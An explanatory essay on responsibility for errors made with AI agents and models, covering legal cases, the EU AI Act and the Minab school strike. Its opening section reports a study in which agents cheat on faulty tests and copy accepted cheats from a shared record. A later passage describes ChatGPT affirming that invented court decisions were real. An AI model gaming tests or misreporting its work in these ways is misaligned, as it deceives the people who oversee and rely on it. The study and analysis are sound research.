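Agents that work from a shared record can also pick up bad habits from each other, such as reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied it in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and no human participants. The agents worked on programming problems that each had one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade agents to cheat on the tests and told them to report a task they could not complete as specified.

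Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7 per cent of the time when working alone. In teams, 4 per cent of agents cheated after seeing only honest work, compared with 94 per cent of those that had seen a teammate's cheat marked "accepted". The record showed them that cheating was tolerated and how to do it. Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

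Catching the cheat did not fully stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. Warnings were much less effective once the cheat had been accepted. When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test and the rule, 20 per cent of agents still cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, compared with 82 per cent if it had already been accepted.

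Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. The cheating did not always last, since every agent in these networks followed the rule on the next problem.

The experiments put unusual pressure on the agents because honest work always failed a test. They also can't show whether people would copy an agent's cheat, or whether a person's approval would encourage agents as much as an automatic label did. If approval did, a careless click on "allow" could do more harm in a group than with a single agent, because other agents might treat the approved work as an example.

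Suppose several doctors use agents that draft letters based on a shared store of approved letters. One agent writes "medicines checked against the drug chart" without checking, and a busy doctor signs the letter, which then enters the store. Other agents might copy the false sentence along with the layout. The hospital could reduce this risk by comparing the doses with the chart before a letter enters the store. It should also remove any letter later found to be wrong, instead of only marking it as rejected, although Vaid has yet to test whether removal stops agents from copying the error.

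## Who answers for the team's errors

If a discharge letter gives the wrong diuretic dose and the patient ends up back in hospital, the obvious person to blame is the doctor who signed it. That is fair if the doctor had the drug chart open and didn't look at it, but much less fair if the hospital gave the doctor forty letters to approve in an hour.

One way to tell such cases apart is to ask whether the person named as responsible had four things:

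- information = they could see, or easily find out, the fact that would have revealed the error
- authority = they could reject or change the result
- time = they had long enough to check, given their other work
- skill = they could recognise the error when they looked at it

Someone who had all four could have prevented the error. If one was missing, we need to ask who controlled it. A manager who sets the workload controls the doctor's time, and a developer who decides what appears on the screen controls much of the information. The doctor may still share the blame for signing a letter they knew they hadn't checked.

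This test is about blame, which is separate from compensation. Courts often make employers pay for their employees' mistakes even when the employer did nothing wrong, so an injured patient may be compensated before everyone agrees who was at fault.

The missing condition tends to differ between modes:

| Mode | What the person often lacks | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| The person steers | Information about which details the model guessed | The developer, by marking details that aren't in the source record |
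| The model advises | Skill in telling good advice from bad | The hospital, by telling doctors how their cases turned out |
| Both contribute | Information about who checked what | The team, by assigning each fact to someone |
| Control is handed over | Time to understand the case | Whoever sets the referral rule and the staffing |
| The person supervises agents | Time to check every action | Whoever decides how much work the agents do |

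When a model handles a case without a doctor seeing it and gets it wrong, no doctor could have prevented the error. Responsibility falls on whoever decided which cases the model could handle alone. Similarly, if a hospital plants errors in draft letters and finds that its doctors miss most of them, it can't reasonably blame the next doctor who misses one.

### Blaming the nearest person, or the machine

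*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes people who take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had limited control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the system, at the operator's expense.

Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) points out that software controls a modern aircraft for most of a flight, while US rules hold the pilots responsible throughout. Holding them responsible makes sense because it gives them a strong incentive to stay alert, but the incentive does little good if they can't tell what the software is doing.

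The people in Elish's examples were not always blameless. One of them, according to Memex's *Moral crumple zones*, was the safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety management. Prosecutors charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but not the company. The driver could have braked in time by watching the road. The criticism is that only the driver was held criminally responsible, even though Uber had given one person a monotonous task and done little to keep them attentive.

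People can also look for different remedies depending on how an accident is described. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, later investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, calls automation bias a primary cause, because the ship's combat system had labelled the airliner as a fighter jet and the crew trusted the label over contradictory data. Someone who blames the crew's errors might retrain the crew, while someone who blames automation bias would also change the display.

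The opposite risk is that people use the machine as an excuse. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer relied on wrong advice about bereavement fares from the airline's website chatbot. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay, because the chatbot was part of its website. Crootof warns of a less visible version, "moral offloading", in which a person feels fewer qualms about a hard decision because they have left it to a machine.

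After a single error, the hospital can blame the doctor for signing the letter while the doctor blames the model for drafting it. Asking who controlled the information, authority, time and skill helps here because it doesn't require choosing between their accounts.

### Human oversight as a legal duty

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include systems for sorting job applications or assessing claims for public benefits, listed in Annex III, and AI in certain regulated products under Annex I, such as many medical devices. *Article 14* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

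The person in charge of oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Unusually for a law, Article 14 also names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Oversight measures must help the person "remain aware" of this tendency.

When a system identifies someone remotely, for example by their face, the law generally requires two people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. If each catches half of the false matches and their mistakes are independent, together they catch three-quarters. The gain is smaller if the same resemblance fools both.

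None of these duties applies yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reported in July that amendments delaying many of the high-risk rules were in force. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those in Annex I. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, and a lawyer's ordinary chatbot would not normally count as high-risk.

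Article 14 deals mainly with information and authority. Article 26 adds that organisations using a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article mentions time, though "support" could include it. A hospital could give its doctors an override button and a training course but only two minutes per letter.

The main objection to such duties is that they assume people can catch the system's errors. In experiments people often don't, as when flawed advice misled the physicians and the testers approved dangerous commands. Awareness is a particularly weak remedy, because the physicians were misled even though they had been trained to evaluate a model's output. Crootof similarly argues that putting a human in the loop of a military system does not solve the problem by itself.

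Under the AI Act, the company that provides a system must make people aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that users' working conditions also cause the bias, and the provider doesn't control those. It is also hard to see how a regulator would prove that a doctor wasn't aware enough of a bias.

Defenders of oversight can reply that, besides catching errors, it lets people contest decisions and makes officials accountable for them. Someone who loses a benefit needs a person who can hear their objection, explain the decision and change it. The official in charge also has to answer to superiors, courts and ultimately voters, which helps make the decision legitimate. A system with nobody in charge would lack both safeguards, even if it were more accurate.

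A reviewer's task is also easier when someone contests a decision. A doctor who checks twelve letters has to look for an error that may not exist. If a patient says "I can't open these bottles", the doctor has one specific claim to consider, and it contains information the model never had. A reviewer could therefore be poor at finding errors unprompted but still useful to people who object.

This is a good argument for keeping a person in charge of decisions about benefits, jobs and loans, where the affected person can object and the organisation can reverse the decision. It works only if the reviewer has the time and authority to change the result. A later reversal does not help where the harm is immediate and permanent, so the check has to work beforehand.

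### Lawyers and invented citations

Responsibility for errors in court filings rests fairly clearly with the right person. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an early example, a New York lawyer used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against an airline. ChatGPT invented several court decisions, and when the lawyer asked whether they were real, it replied that they were. A colleague signed the filing without reading the decisions it cited. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the decisions after the court questioned them.

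The lawyers could have prevented the error by searching for the decisions in a legal database, which takes minutes, and removing them from the filing. A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its legal basis. Relying on the model without checking its answer fails that duty, so it can't serve as a defence.

Responsibility is less clear when people represent themselves. They may have no access to a legal database and may not know how to find a precedent. Courts still have to protect the other side from false citations, but it makes sense to punish a lawyer more severely for the same mistake.

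Sanctions have not stopped parties from relying on invented material. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, collects decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had done this, along with some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The earlier counts in the table come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), and the latest from Vaquill, a software vendor.

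| Date | Cases in the database | Average added per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | – |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

Of the 2,184 cases, 1,492 were in the United States. The growth in cases suggests that holding the right person responsible is not enough to prevent the error. It does not show that lawyers are becoming more careless, because more of them now use AI and courts may have become better at spotting invented citations. The count also leaves out filings that nobody caught.

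A law firm could check every citation against a legal database before filing, whether or not a model helped with the draft. That would catch invented decisions, but somebody would still have to read the real ones to see whether they support the argument, as the dermatologists had to read CORA's citations.

### A consultant's report

A client who pays for a professional report relies on the firm to check it. In 2025, Deloitte Australia delivered a report on the welfare compliance system to the Australian government under a contract worth about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, an academic, noticed that it cited publications that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. In the new version, it disclosed that it had used a GPT-4o model, which the original had not mentioned.

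This settled who would answer to the client, but not how the errors arose, because Deloitte did not publicly confirm that AI had produced them. The government department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed, while critics in parliament wanted a larger refund. For the client, though, the cause of the errors did not matter, because Deloitte chose the tools, the staff and the schedule, and so controlled all four conditions.

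The department was in a weaker position to catch the errors. It could have checked the footnotes, but it had hired experts partly to avoid that work, and nobody had told it that a model was involved. Being told about the model would have given the department a reason to check, but wouldn't have made it responsible for the errors.

Undisclosed use can be more dangerous when a report leads directly to action. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) mentions a US special operations analyst whose chatbot falsely indicated that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. An officer who receives such a report may have the authority to act on it but no way to know where the claim came from.

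### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Other counts differ, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, a platform built by Palantir that combines intelligence and recommends targets.

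Torpey summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review described three failures: bad intelligence, outdated satellite imagery and over-reliance on Maven. US databases still listed the school as a military facility, although walls had apparently separated it from the neighbouring base by 2017. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The school also had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

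Some users reportedly expected Maven to flag old records and contradictions, though it is unclear why. Work on target lists now took minutes instead of hours, and the pace of the attack left less time to confirm targets further. The military had also cut its specialist staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90 per cent. Central Command, which ran the campaign, had one of these staff left, down from ten. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site before the launch.

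Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. People familiar with its contracts said the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data. After the strike, Palantir added features that look for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. This suggests that such a check was feasible earlier, but it doesn't show that Palantir had a duty to provide one. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for these features.

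Earlier reports gave AI a smaller role. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was an unlikely cause and human error was more likely. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) also cites sources who blamed people. These reports conflict with the later one less than it seems, because trusting software to do a check it doesn't do is also a human error. But they do show how much the public account depends on which anonymous officials are speaking.

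It is also unclear what part a pre-trained model played. Maven combines several kinds of software. The New York Times reported that Anthropic's Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets, while The Decoder said Claude had suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. No published finding links Claude to the choice of this site.

The Pentagon could settle some of these questions, but it had not published its findings by 26 November. Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. In October, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) relayed another Bloomberg story, which said senior officials intended to hold the findings back until after the elections. The Pentagon says the incident is still under investigation, and the US government has not publicly accepted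 responsibility.

A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and that the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". That wording matters legally because, as Crootof explains, neither international nor domestic law gives civilians a remedy for a genuine accident of war. Crootof therefore proposes a system to compensate them. Crootof also thinks blaming the technology would be a mistake, because the military designed the process for choosing targets and scrapped safeguards against this kind of error.

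### How much control each person had

The table applies the test to the three cases.

| | Lawyer who files invented citations | Firm that wrote the consultancy report | Personnel who reviewed the Minab target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Could look up each decision | Could look up each reference | The analyst's warning was in a separate system, but public sources showed a school |
| Authority | Could remove the citation | Could correct the report | Not publicly known |
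| Time | Usually enough | The firm set its own schedule | Reportedly very short |
| Skill | Part of the job | Part of the job | Some reportedly misunderstood what the software checked |
| Who has answered publicly | The lawyer, sometimes with the firm | The firm | Nobody |

In the legal cases, the person who officially made the decision was also in control of it, and the model changed only how the error arose. The consultancy case shows that an organisation can answer for an error without anyone identifying the employee who missed it. This is often fairer, provided the organisation doesn't quietly pass the whole penalty on to a junior employee.

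People approved the attack in Minab, but we can infer very little from that alone about how much control they had. If the reports are right, punishing only the last person to approve the target would create a moral crumple zone, because others had set the pace, left the databases unconnected and cut the specialist teams. Blaming Maven would also excuse those people. A useful Pentagon report would state who could have removed the school from the list, what they saw on screen, how long they had, and how often reviewers had rejected Maven's other recommendations.
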